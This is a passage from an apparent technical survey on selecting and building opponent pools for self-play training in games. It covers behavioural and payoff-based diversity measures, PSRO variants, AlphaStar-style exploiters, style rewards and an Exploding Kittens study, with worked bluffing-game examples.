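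Jing and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much a trajectory reveals about which policy produced it. If the n policies are equally likely and both measures use trajectories containing the same information, this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policies' trajectories. They estimate it by training a classifier q to predict the policy k from a player's observations and actions h. The average of log n + log q(k | h) never exceeds the true mutual information, so a poor classifier makes a pool look less varied than it is. The classifier also needs retraining whenever the pool changes.

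A classifier can also detect trivial habits. Suppose one policy chooses the left of two equivalent options 60% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. After 100 such choices, counting the left choices identifies the policy about 98% of the time.

In games with hidden information, the result depends on what the classifier can see. In one hand of the bluffing game, seeing the bettor's card and action gives the classifier 0.347 nats of information about whether the bettor always or never bluffs. Seeing only the action gives 0.216 nats, because either type of bettor could bet. A classifier used to select checkpoints should see what the acting player sees, because the aim is to find policies that act differently with the same cards.

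### Comparing the states that policies visit

Another family of measures compares how often policies visit each state, regardless of the actions that led there. These measures ignore the idle footballer's button presses if they leave the state unchanged. But they also ignore the distance between states, so two policies that visit neighbouring squares count as no more alike than two that stay at opposite ends of the board.

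Fu and colleagues therefore pair states from the two policies and average the distance between them. In a five-by-five grid, they compared a path near the diagonal with a similar path and with a path along the edge. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actions was log 2 in both comparisons. The earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of visited states into the other, was 5.7 for the similar path and 11.3 for the path along the edge.

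Comparing policies by the states they visit requires games from every policy and a sensible measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for positions on a pitch and much harder for hands of cards. If the distance uses only public information, a bluff looks the same as a bet with a strong card. If it includes the hidden cards, two identical policies can look different because they were dealt different hands. Playing every checkpoint on the same deals removes much of that noise.

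### Greedy selection with a minimum strength

Measures of difference favour bad policies unless something excludes them, because there are many more ways to play badly than well. Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, solved this for simulated drivers by setting a minimum success rate and then choosing the most distinct policies that met it. Adapted to an opponent pool, their method is:

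```
eligible = checkpoints that score at least the minimum
           against a fixed set of reference opponents
chosen = [strongest eligible checkpoint]

while the pool has free slots and eligible checkpoints remain:
    for each eligible checkpoint not yet chosen:
        gap = distance to the nearest chosen checkpoint
    if the largest gap is too small: stop
    add the checkpoint with the largest gap
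```

Shiroshita and colleagues start from a random policy instead of the strongest. Suppose the pool has three slots and five bettors are strong enough to enter it, bluffing with 0%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 100% of their weak cards. If the procedure starts from the 50% bettor and uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, it adds the 0% and 100% bettors. Selection by entropy would keep the 5%, 50% and 95% bettors.

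The drivers had to turn right across oncoming traffic. Shiroshita and colleagues saved a snapshot every 20,000 steps across many training runs, 14,400 in total, and 3,926 of these snapshots completed at least 90% of the test scenarios. The 50 that the procedure chose drove paths 2.90 metres apart on average, compared with 1.48 for 50 chosen at random, and their success rate was almost the same (92.9% against 93.6%). Much of that gain is expected, since the procedure selects for distance between paths, but the chosen set also came closer to covering a separate collection of plausible paths. With only 300 snapshots, the advantage was much smaller (1.66 metres against 1.32), so it helps to save many candidates before selecting.

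The minimum score should be well above that of random play but well below the best checkpoint's, because a high minimum can discard a useful opponent, just as the K-best rule can.

Fu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a related greedy method, which repeatedly takes the strongest policy that is far enough from those already chosen. A greedy search for M policies at least δ/2 apart achieves at least as much total reward as the best set of M policies at least δ apart. Each greedy choice can rule out at most one member of the best set, because two members within δ/2 of the same policy would be less than δ apart. So after i − 1 choices, at least one of the best set's top i members is still available. The argument relies on the triangle inequality, so it works with the Jensen–Shannon distance but not with KL.

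Other researchers balance strength against difference instead of setting a minimum. *SEERL* (2020) combines a performance term with KL divergence to select saved policies for a group that acts jointly. *Evo-B&B* (2026), which evolves decision rules for an optimisation solver, compares the rules on a fixed set of recorded decisions and keeps those with the best trade-offs between performance and dissimilarity. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) uses a pool-wide measure, the determinant of a table of pairwise similarities. The determinant is zero if any two policies are identical, so it is better for comparing pools without duplicates than for pruning a pool that has them.

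Selecting opponents by how they act can pick the wrong ones even when behaviour is measured perfectly. Two bettors who bluff with 60% and 100% of their weak cards have a divergence of 0.164 nats, but the caller's best response to both is to call every bet. Two who bluff with 30% and 37% have a divergence of only 0.003 nats, yet the caller should always fold to the first and always call the second. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same mismatch in test partners for cooperative agents. Partners chosen for varied behaviour had less varied best responses than partners chosen by comparing best responses directly.

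## Selecting checkpoints by which opponents they beat

Developers can play checkpoints against each other to find out whether a difference in play affects who wins, which they cannot learn by comparing actions. Researchers have built several diversity scores from the results of these games. These scores detect useful differences that action-based scores miss, but some rise when the pool fills with copies, and none accounts for opponents missing from the pool.

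### The payoff matrix

To build a payoff matrix, the developer plays every pair of stored policies against each other, with equal time in each seat, and records policy i's average result against policy j as Aᵢⱼ. In a zero-sum game Aⱼᵢ is −Aᵢⱼ, so n policies need n(n − 1)/2 matchups. For the four policies with fixed habits in the bluffing game, the matrix in chips per hand is:

| | Never bluff, never call | Never bluff, always call | Always bluff, always call | Always bluff, never call | Row average |
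|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff, never call | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Never bluff, always call | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bluff, always call | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Always bluff, never call | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In larger games each cell is an estimate. After N games, its 95% margin of error is about 1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For a win rate near 50%, σ is 0.5, so a margin of 5 percentage points takes 384 games and a margin of 1 point takes 9,604. A pool of 50 checkpoints has 1,225 matchups, which take about 470,000 games at the 5-point margin. Because the checkpoints are frozen, the developer estimates each matchup only once, and adding a fifty-first checkpoint takes about 19,000 more games.

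Card games need more hands to distinguish checkpoints by their winnings. Against an opponent who always calls, a bettor who bluffs with 30% of weak cards earns 0.35 chips per hand, and one who bluffs with 37% earns 0.315. Telling them apart takes about 18,000 hands each, even though the best response is to fold to the first bettor and call the second. Using the same deals for both reduces that number.

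### Splitting the matrix into skill and cycles

Each policy's row average rᵢ serves as its skill rating. Subtracting the difference in ratings from each cell leaves a cyclic remainder C:

Aᵢⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ + Cᵢⱼ.

Every row of C sums to zero, so wins against some policies exactly offset losses to others. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that this split is unique. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) gives an equivalent formula for the remainder, Cᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼₖ + Aₖᵢ), which sums the results around each triangle of policies i, j and k, then averages those sums over k.

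In the bluffing game, the remainder is a single loop. "Never bluff, never call" beats "never bluff, always call", which beats "always bluff, always call", which beats "always bluff, never call", which beats the first, each by 3/8 of a chip. These are the four strategies in the best-response cycle. The remainder accounts for 82% of the sum of squared payoffs, and the ratings account for 18%.

The ratings also depend on which policies are in the pool. "Always bluff, always call" has the highest rating here and "never bluff, never call" the lowest. If the pool gains three more copies of "never bluff, always call", the highest and lowest policies swap places, though no policy has changed.

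The same split works for win rates if the developer converts them to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and caps win rates of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds would be infinite. According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities only if the cyclic remainder of the log-odds is zero.

A large remainder does not prove that a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B by 0.1, A beats C by 0.1, and B beats C by 1. A beats both opponents, but B has a higher rating than A. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which every margin is 1/3. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) warns more generally that such decompositions may not preserve who beats whom.

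It is therefore worth counting cycles directly, as *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) does. This can be done with a matrix that has a 1 wherever the row policy beats the column policy and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by itself twice gives a new matrix in which each policy's diagonal entry is the number of three-policy cycles that include it. Sampling error makes three equally strong policies appear to form a cycle about a quarter of the time, so only wins larger than the margin of error should get a 1.

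### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games share a shape in which height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that skill. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles beat one another, and narrows towards very weak and very strong play.

They introduced Nash clustering to measure the width. It finds an equilibrium mixture over all the policies, groups the policies in it, removes them and repeats. *JiangJun* (2023) found the predicted shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform. In chess, the 2021 study found no clusters much larger than 50, and its training process converged when the starting population had at least 50 members. This suggests that a pool needs enough slots to cover the widest level it must pass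 through.

But chess and Xiangqi have no hidden information, and a game that requires randomising may not narrow in the same way at the top. In the bluffing game, all four habits form one cluster because the equilibrium mixture that spreads its probability most evenly uses all of them. A plateau in ratings alone is not a good reason to shrink the pool.

### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a score that ignores differences with no effect on results and ignores policies that merely lose in new ways. Their effective diversity is

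Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0),

where p is an equilibrium mixture for a game in which each player picks one stored policy. It counts the wins among policies that the mixture uses, weighted by how often each pair meets.

In rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, p gives each move a probability of 1/3. Three of the nine pairings are wins for the row player, so effective diversity is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If the pool gains a second rock, the two copies share rock's probability and effective diversity stays at 1/3.

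The effective diversity score can depend on which equilibrium the solver returns. In the bluffing game, one equilibrium assigns probability 2/3 to "never bluff, always call" and 1/3 to "always bluff, never call". Those two policies tie, so the score is zero. The most even equilibrium gives 7/81, or about 0.086, for the same pool. Balduzzi and colleagues specify the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which removes the ambiguity.

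Effective diversity is also zero whenever one policy beats all the others, even if the weaker policies form a full cycle that a learner may need to practice against.

### The determinantal score

In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a diversity score on determinantal point processes, which draw random subsets and favour those whose members are dissimilar. Two policies count as similar if their rows in the payoff matrix point in similar directions. The score is the expected size of the subset, which equals the sum of λ/(1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the payoff matrix multiplied by its transpose.

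For rock-paper-scissors, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the score is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Adding a second rock changes the eigenvalues to 5, 5, 0 and 0 and raises the score to 5/6 + 5/6, or about 1.67. The paper's appendix also gives 1.67 but does not mention that this is higher than the score without the duplicate. With k rocks, the score is (2k + 1)/(k + 1), so ten rocks, one paper and one scissors score about 1.91. The score rises because each copy of rock counts as another opponent, which increases the norms of the paper and scissors rows.

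Perez Nieves and colleagues also discuss two ways of scaling the matrix. One scales each row to length 1. The other, which they use in a variant of their method, divides every entry by the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The table shows the results of both scalings for rock-paper-scissors, for the same pool with a second rock, and for rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, X, that beats each of the other three by 2/5.

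| Pool | Effective diversity | Determinantal, unscaled | Rows scaled | Whole matrix scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.333 | 1.500 | 1.200 | 0.667 |
| With a second rock | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.325 | 0.667 |
| With X | 0 | 2.149 | 1.845 | 0.731 |

Scaling the rows doesn't remove the reward for a duplicate. Scaling the whole matrix removes it in this example, but not in general. For example, adding a second X to the pool with X raises the score from 0.731 to 0.766. The paper also states that the row-scaled score can't exceed half the rank of the matrix, but this bound is wrong, because rock-paper-scissors has rank 2 and scores 1.2. The proof supports a limit of half the number of policies, which is 1.5 for rock-paper-scissors.

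In a pool full of near-copies, a rising determinantal score may mean only that one style has become more common. A developer should merge the copies first and compare pools of equal size, with payoffs in the same units. The score is still useful for choosing which policies to add. In the example, it rates X much higher than a second rock, while effective diversity falls to zero when X is added. It also works when the pool contains duplicates, unlike the determinant itself. *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2022) used expected subset size for that reason, because repeated items left the determinant with no training signal.

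The most relevant test for a checkpoint pool used a payoff table of 888 agents from AlphaStar's training. With a population of about 50, Perez Nieves and colleagues' method reached lower exploitability than the methods they compared it with. But each member could be a mixture of the 888 agents, so the result doesn't show that 50 stored checkpoints would be enough.

### The mixtures a pool can express

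In the bluffing game, we can plot each policy as a point on a square, with its bluffing rate on the horizontal axis and its calling rate on the vertical axis. A pool can reach every point in the shape whose corners are its policies by changing how often each policy is sampled. Adding a copy of a policy doesn't change the shape. The pool can play the equilibrium only if the shape contains the point (1/3, 2/3).

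In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this set of mixtures the policy hull. They measure a pool by its population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best mixture in the hull. They object to earlier diversity scores because a pool can become more diverse by those scores without its population exploitability falling.

A more exploitable pool can have a higher determinantal score, as two pools from the bluffing game show. The first contains "never bluff, never call", "never bluff, always call" and "always bluff, always call". Drawing them equally often gives the exact equilibrium, so population exploitability is zero. The second replaces "never bluff, always call" with "always bluff, never call". Its best mixture bluffs two thirds of the time and calls two thirds of the time, with an exploitability of 1/12. But the second pool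 has a determinantal score of 0.72, against 0.32 for the first, because its members beat each other by larger margins. Scaling the rows makes the scores almost equal, at 1.19 for the second pool and 1.20 for the first. Effective diversity ranks the pools correctly, at 0 for the second and 1/12 for the first.

Many earlier methods try to enlarge a different shape, which Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape. It consists of all mixtures of the rows of the payoff matrix, so it describes the results a pool can achieve against a given set of opponents. Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability.

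The counterexample gives one player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors. Each improved move beats the ordinary move of the same name instead of drawing with it, and otherwise gets the usual results. The player's pool holds ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the opponent's pool holds only rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. Improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against those opponents, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged. An even mixture of ordinary and improved rock gets new results, so adding it enlarges the gamescape.

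Against an opponent who can also play scissors, the original pool can guarantee an average of 1/5 per game. Adding improved scissors raises this to 1/3, while adding the mixture of rocks leaves it at 1/5. The payoff matrix was a misleading guide to which one to add because no player in it played scissors.

### Measuring distance in policy space

Yao and colleagues therefore reward a new policy π for its distance from the nearest mixture μ that the pool can already express. When training π against the opponents' equilibrium mixture σ, they maximise

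u(π, σ) + λ min_μ E[KL(π(s), μ(s))],

where u is π's average payoff and the expectation runs over information states s that π reaches against σ. The mixture μ uses the weighting by reach probability that makes drawing one policy per game equivalent to a single behavioural strategy. Finding the nearest mixture exactly is expensive, so they sample mixtures from the pool and use the closest.

Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability, because every earlier mixture remains available, but it may not lower it. For example, a bluffing pool might contain only "never bluff, never call" and "always bluff, always call". Its best mixture has an exploitability of 1/12. Adding either of the other two habits enlarges the hull by the same area, but "never bluff, always call" cuts population exploitability to zero, while "always bluff, never call" leaves it at 1/12. Selecting by the payoff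 term u adds the useful habit, because "never bluff, always call" beats the pool's strongest member and the other habit loses to it. Distance works better alongside a strength criterion than as a replacement for one.

The experiments agree. They added the distance reward to the double-oracle method PSRO. In Leduc hold'em, average exploitability over three runs depended on λ as follows, where λ = 0 is ordinary PSRO:

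| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

A moderate reward cut exploitability by 40%, but the largest raised it above the level with no reward. Even the best result, about a third of an ante per hand, is far from equilibrium. In an artificial game where a player must learn to cover seven separate regions of a plane, exploitability fell from 0.409 without the reward to 0.017 with λ = 2. Yao and colleagues could not compute exploitability in an eight-card version of Goofspiel, but their agents won 58% to 64% of games against three other versions of PSRO.

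The Leduc and Goofspiel comparisons left out the determinantal method, which reportedly does not scale to reinforcement learning. The results therefore support rewarding distance, but do not show that it works better than determinantal diversity in card games. In the Leduc runs, calculating the distance took 7.9% of the computing time, while playing matches between policies to fill in the payoff matrix took 31.3%.

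### Combining actions and results

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, argue that a developer should measure both behaviour and results, because a slight difference in a policy can change its reward greatly. Their training objective adds two bonuses to a new policy's payoff, one of which grows with the divergence between the states and actions that the new policy produces and those of the existing equilibrium mixture. In large games, they approximate this divergence by training a network to make predictions on familiar states and actions and treating large errors as signs of novelty.

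The second bonus is the squared distance from the new policy's row of results to the nearest mixture of existing rows. Suppose a pool of rock and paper faces opponents who play rock and paper. Their rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Scissors has the row (−1, 1) and gets a bonus of 4.5, while a second rock gets zero. But a policy that loses every game has the row (−1, −1) and still gets a bonus of 1. Yao and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind can encourage a policy to lose deliberately.

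Comparing checkpoints by their results and comparing them by their actions each cover a weakness of the other. An idle footballer's button presses change the actions but not the results. A rare but decisive difference, such as how two poker policies respond to a large re-raise, can show up clearly in the results. But if no stored opponent makes that re-raise, the two policies' rows of results match, and only comparing their actions at that information state can separate them.

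The evidence supports a cautious combination of methods for choosing among existing checkpoints. The first step is to set a minimum strength and discard a checkpoint as a copy only if both its row of results and its actions nearly match another's. The next is to keep the policies that the maximum-entropy equilibrium uses, then fill the remaining slots with those whose rows are farthest from any mixture of the rows already chosen. Nobody has tested this exact procedure, and most of the published scores were designed to guide the training of new policies.

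### Noise and missing opponents

Sampling error can make identical policies look diverse. Suppose 50 copies of one policy play 400 games per pair, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Their true determinantal score is zero, but noise raises the measured score to about 5, more than three times the score of rock-paper-scissors. Effective diversity stays close to zero because it adds up the small payoffs without first converting them into a count of distinct directions.

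With n evenly matched policies and N games per pair, noise produces eigenvalues up to about 4n/N, which is 0.5 in this example. Ignoring eigenvalues below that level removes most of the false diversity. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites earlier work that estimates noisy payoff matrices similarly, by discarding small singular values. A simpler check is to split the games in half and see whether both halves select the same checkpoints.

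Playing more games cannot correct for opponents that are missing from the pool. In a pool of rock and paper, paper always wins, effective diversity is zero, and rock looks obsolete, so the developer might delete it. If the learner then discovers scissors, the pool no longer contains the only policy that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a policy that appears dominated could always belong to a cycle that the pool only partly contains.

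A developer can reduce this risk by adding columns to the table for scripted players, policies from other training runs and old checkpoints outside the pool. The checkpoints don't need to train against these opponents. If two policies differ only against a strategy that none of these opponents plays, the difference won't appear in the table until someone trains an opponent that plays it.

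## Adding opponents that ordinary self-play does not produce

All the checkpoints from one training run share a history, so they can all miss the same strategies. To fill such gaps, developers can train opponents to beat the pool, reward opponents for playing in a particular style, or bring in players from outside the run. They can also start games from recorded positions, which adds new situations without new opponents. These methods differ greatly in the resources they need, and the best choice depends on whom the finished policy will face.

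### Policy-space response oracles

PSRO builds its pool from best responses instead of snapshots. It starts with at least one policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Play each of one player's stored policies against each of the other's, and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
2. Find an equilibrium of the matrix, as if choosing a policy were the only move in the game. This gives a mixture of stored policies for each player.
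3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pool, and stop when neither earns more than the mixture it was meant to improve on.

In the bluffing game, suppose the pool starts with a bettor who never bluffs and a caller who never calls. The caller can't do better, but the bettor's best response is to always bluff. With that policy added, the equilibrium of the matrix is for the bettor to always bluff, and the caller's best response is to always call. The pool now has both policies for each player, and solving the matrix gives the true equilibrium of bluffing a third of the time and calling two thirds of the time. The best-response cycle goes through the same policies, but PSRO keeps and mixes them.

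Each round requires a new training run for each player, so in large games developers usually have to stop early. The mixture they stop with may be worse than an earlier one. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both players have only the first strategy, exploitability is 1. PSRO adds the second, and the new equilibrium uses only that strategy, which raises exploitability to 2. Playing the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third would have reduced exploitability to 2/3.

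Anytime PSRO looks for the mixture of pool strategies that does best against an opponent who can play any strategy, including those outside the pool. It trains this opponent and adjusts the mixture against it at the same time, using no more games than PSRO. If the opponent's best responses are exact and the adjustment runs for long enough, exploitability can rise only slightly between rounds.

### Why adding a mixed strategy can help more

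In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that contains only rock has an exploitability of 1. Adding paper, the best response, allows a mix of one-third rock and two-thirds paper, which cuts exploitability to 1/3. Adding one policy that plays all three moves equally often cuts it to zero. McAleer and colleagues also tested a version with 50 moves, whose equilibrium uses every move equally. A method that adds only deterministic best responses has to add all 50 moves before the pool can express that equilibrium.

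The ideal policy to add is an equilibrium strategy, but finding one is the original problem, so McAleer and colleagues add a rough approximation. In self-play PSRO, while the usual best response learns to beat the pool, an extra policy learns to beat the best response, which must also play against the extra policy. At the end of the round, the program averages the extra policy over its training, for example by saving checkpoints and drawing one at random, and adds both this average and the best response to the pool. The extra policy learns from games that the program plays anyway, so it needs more computation but no more games.

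Self-play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than PSRO in Leduc hold'em, liar's dice, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. But the right mixture of strategies is harder to learn when one of them keeps changing, and the method tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching methods partway through, though they give no rule for when to switch.

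All these versions choose one policy for a whole game, which can be very inefficient. If a player has two useful options at each of ten decisions, there are 1,024 combinations, each a separate policy. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, store policies in a simplified game tree, so that a player can switch between them partway through a game. They add each new policy at only a few information states, because adding every one everywhere would make the tree grow exponentially.

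### Exploiters in the AlphaStar league

An exploiter also learns a best response, but it usually trains alongside the agent it is trying to beat. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once:

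- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat the whole league.
- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters played stored versions of every agent, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

All twelve agents started from networks that imitated human players. After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting network and look for a different weakness. Exploiters can therefore specialise in strategies that are easy to beat once the main agent has encountered them.

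DeepMind tested the contribution of each type in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The second measure reflects how hard the league as a whole is to exploit. The full league's 284-point Elo advantage over main agents alone corresponds to an expected score of about 84%. If the limit on training steps applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also used more computation, which could explain some of the gain.

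The full league used 384 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and three quarters of them trained exploiters that nobody intended to deploy. The main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit and learned less from later exploiters. An exploiter without a specific goal may also miss weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues gave exploiters specific goals and report that this made them much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

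### The minimax exploiter

An exploiter that gets a reward only for winning learns slowly against a strong opponent, because it rarely wins. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed this up using the frozen main agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. After each action, the exploiter receives

r − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where r is its ordinary reward, and max Q(s′, a) is the value that the main agent assigns to its best action in the next position. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α sets the strength of the signal. The exploiter thus earns more by reaching positions that the main agent considers bad for itself. The extra term disappears at the end of the game.

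The minimax league was tested in the sword-fighting game *For Honor*, using two GPUs and one machine to run the game. Over 100 hours, it produced 16 exploiters that won at least 85% of their duels with the current main agent, compared with 13 for a league with ordinary exploiters. Its main agent won between 66% and 80% of 1,000 duels against each main agent from three other leagues. These results come from the best of three runs for each league, so the typical advantage could be smaller.

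The main agent's estimate can also mislead the exploiter. A trap works because the victim overrates the position, and this reward discourages the exploiter from entering such positions. Bairamian and colleagues set α to only 0.01 in *For Honor*. In Connect Four, an agent trained only on its opponent's imperfect evaluations failed to learn. A simpler reward is sometimes better. In a boxing game, an agent rewarded for every punch it landed learned faster than the minimax exploiter.

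### Styles imposed through rewards

A developer can decide how an opponent should play and reward it for playing that way, instead of looking for a weakness. If the bettor in the bluffing game earns an extra β chips for each bluff, bluffing earns more than giving up whenever the caller calls less than (2 + β)/3 of bets. With β above 1, the bettor bluffs however often the caller calls, so the caller always has a bluffer to practise against.

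*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) used this approach in *Blade & Soul*, training aggressive, balanced and defensive agents at the same time. The aggressive agent received the largest penalties for letting time pass and for staying away from its opponent. The defensive agent received neither penalty, and its reward put more weight on its own health. All three added checkpoints to a shared pool and drew opponents from it.

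Oh and colleagues also trained three agents with the same rewards but separate pools. They tested all six agents against checkpoints of the other two styles from the separate pools. The table shows their win rates.

| Style | Separate pools | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| Balanced | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| Defensive | 56.5% | 75.3% |

The aggressive agent gained almost nothing. Oh and colleagues think this is because it forces every opponent into a close fight, so it has similar experiences whatever the opponent's style. The agents that used the shared pool had already met all three styles, though not these particular opponents. They therefore generalised within known styles, but the test didn't measure how they would handle a fourth.

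Each style requires another learner, whose reward is no longer only for winning. The defensive agent's matches lasted 179.9 seconds on average, so nearly all ran to the three-minute limit. Such an agent can be a useful training partner even if it is not a good choice to deploy. Against professional players, the aggressive agent won 11 of 12 matches, the balanced agent 5 of 12 and the defensive agent 5 of 10.

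### Scripted and human-like opponents

A scripted opponent needs no training and can keep a style in the pool indefinitely, but the learner may memorise its mistakes. A developer can also alter an existing policy. According to Oh and colleagues, the poker program Pluribus used versions of its basic strategy that favoured raising, calling or folding. Pluribus used them when searching ahead, but the same method can produce training opponents. For example, if a policy bluffs a third of the time, multiplying the weight on betting by five and rescaling the probabilities raises that rate to 71%.

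Imitating human games can supply strategies that a learner would almost never find by chance. In StarCraft, a player has to carry out thousands of steps correctly before an unfamiliar army is useful. AlphaStar learned to imitate human games before self-play began. During self-play, training penalized it for departing from the imitation policy and, in some games, rewarded it for following a build order sampled from human play. In tests of main agents, Vinyals and colleagues measured an Elo of 149 with no human data, 1,020 when only the starting network came from human games, and 1,540 with all three uses of human data. The game's built-in "very easy" bot scored 418. This method needs a large collection of human games, and it does less to prepare a policy for strategies that people don't play.

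### Starting from recorded positions

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* uses recorded games without imitating the players. With probability β, a training game starts from a recorded position, including its hidden information; otherwise it starts normally. The current policy then plays both sides, so the method needs no record of anyone's actions and no extra opponents. The players in the recordings must be skilled enough to reach important positions, but their strategy can be poor.

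The experiments used versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel in which players choose an action by walking across a grid. A script that walked correctly but chose its actions at random produced 1,000 games for each setup. When each walk took 20 steps, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel learned nothing useful, while training from recorded positions continued to reduce exploitability.

Starting games from recorded positions can give players false beliefs about hidden information. Suppose the caller in the bluffing game always starts facing a bet from a recorded player who bluffed with every weak card. Half of those bets are bluffs, so the caller learns to call every time, even if the current bettor never bluffs. In a game designed to show this problem, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7.

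The remedy is to tell both players whether the game started from a recording. They can then learn separate strategies for the two cases while sharing what they learn about moving around the grid. Exploitability was low again when the players had this label and half the games started normally. At deployment, the developer sets the label to "normal start". The method requires a simulator that can restore complete positions, and it can't help with situations missing from the recordings.

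### The Alpha-Kitten experiments

*Alpha-Kitten* (November 2026) compares different pools in two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten from the deck loses unless they have a card to defuse it.

The study first trained agents against a random player using five algorithms. In four of the five recipes, a new network learned to copy six teachers and then played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and its own snapshots. The fifth recipe started from random weights, with the random player as its only fixed opponent. The study ran each recipe once with PPO and once with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each game's result with the average result for a batch of games against the same opponent.

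The ten runs produced 100 checkpoints for evaluation. Checkpoints from the same recipe played one another, and the ten best from each recipe entered a 50-agent tournament. The top 20 then played 2,000 games per pair in a playoff. They also played the random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information in text form. The evaluation took 1.33 million games in total. The table shows win rates against these four opponents and the average playoff place, which is based on the number of opponents beaten.

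| Recipe | Language models | Random player | Rule-based bot | Playoff place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six varied teachers, 40% reserve | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Six varied teachers | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Six GRPO checkpoints | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Six PPO checkpoints | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| No teachers | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

With the reserve, each opponent selection had a 40% chance of being limited to fixed opponents. The other selections could also pick a fixed opponent, so fixed opponents made up 58% to 60% of selections near the end of training. The two GRPO-teacher runs, which had no reserve, finished at about 30%.

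The recipe with the reserve did best against all four outsiders, but its three playoff agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th. The other varied-teacher recipe differed only in having no reserve. Adding the reserve raised the win rate against language models by about 7 percentage points but worsened the average playoff place from 14.0 to 17.7. The leading recipe averaged 5.4, so most of the gap has other causes, and the reserve itself seems to have hurt playoff results only modestly.

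The language models are the fairest test, because the rule-based bot was in the training pool of both varied-teacher recipes. They also play differently from the trained agents. One of the strongest moves in the game is to answer an attack by passing the accumulated turns back with two more added. Trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks, Gemma in 3.7% and Qwen in 0.6%. An agent that trains mainly against its own snapshots therefore spends much of its time preparing for a move that the language models rarely make.

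All 20 playoff agents came from GRPO runs, so each row of the table depends on a single training run. The study tested only one reserve size. The PPO runs finished with about three times the action entropy of the GRPO runs, but none of their checkpoints reached the playoff. This is another reason not to select opponents by entropy alone.

### Varied teachers and ranking cycles

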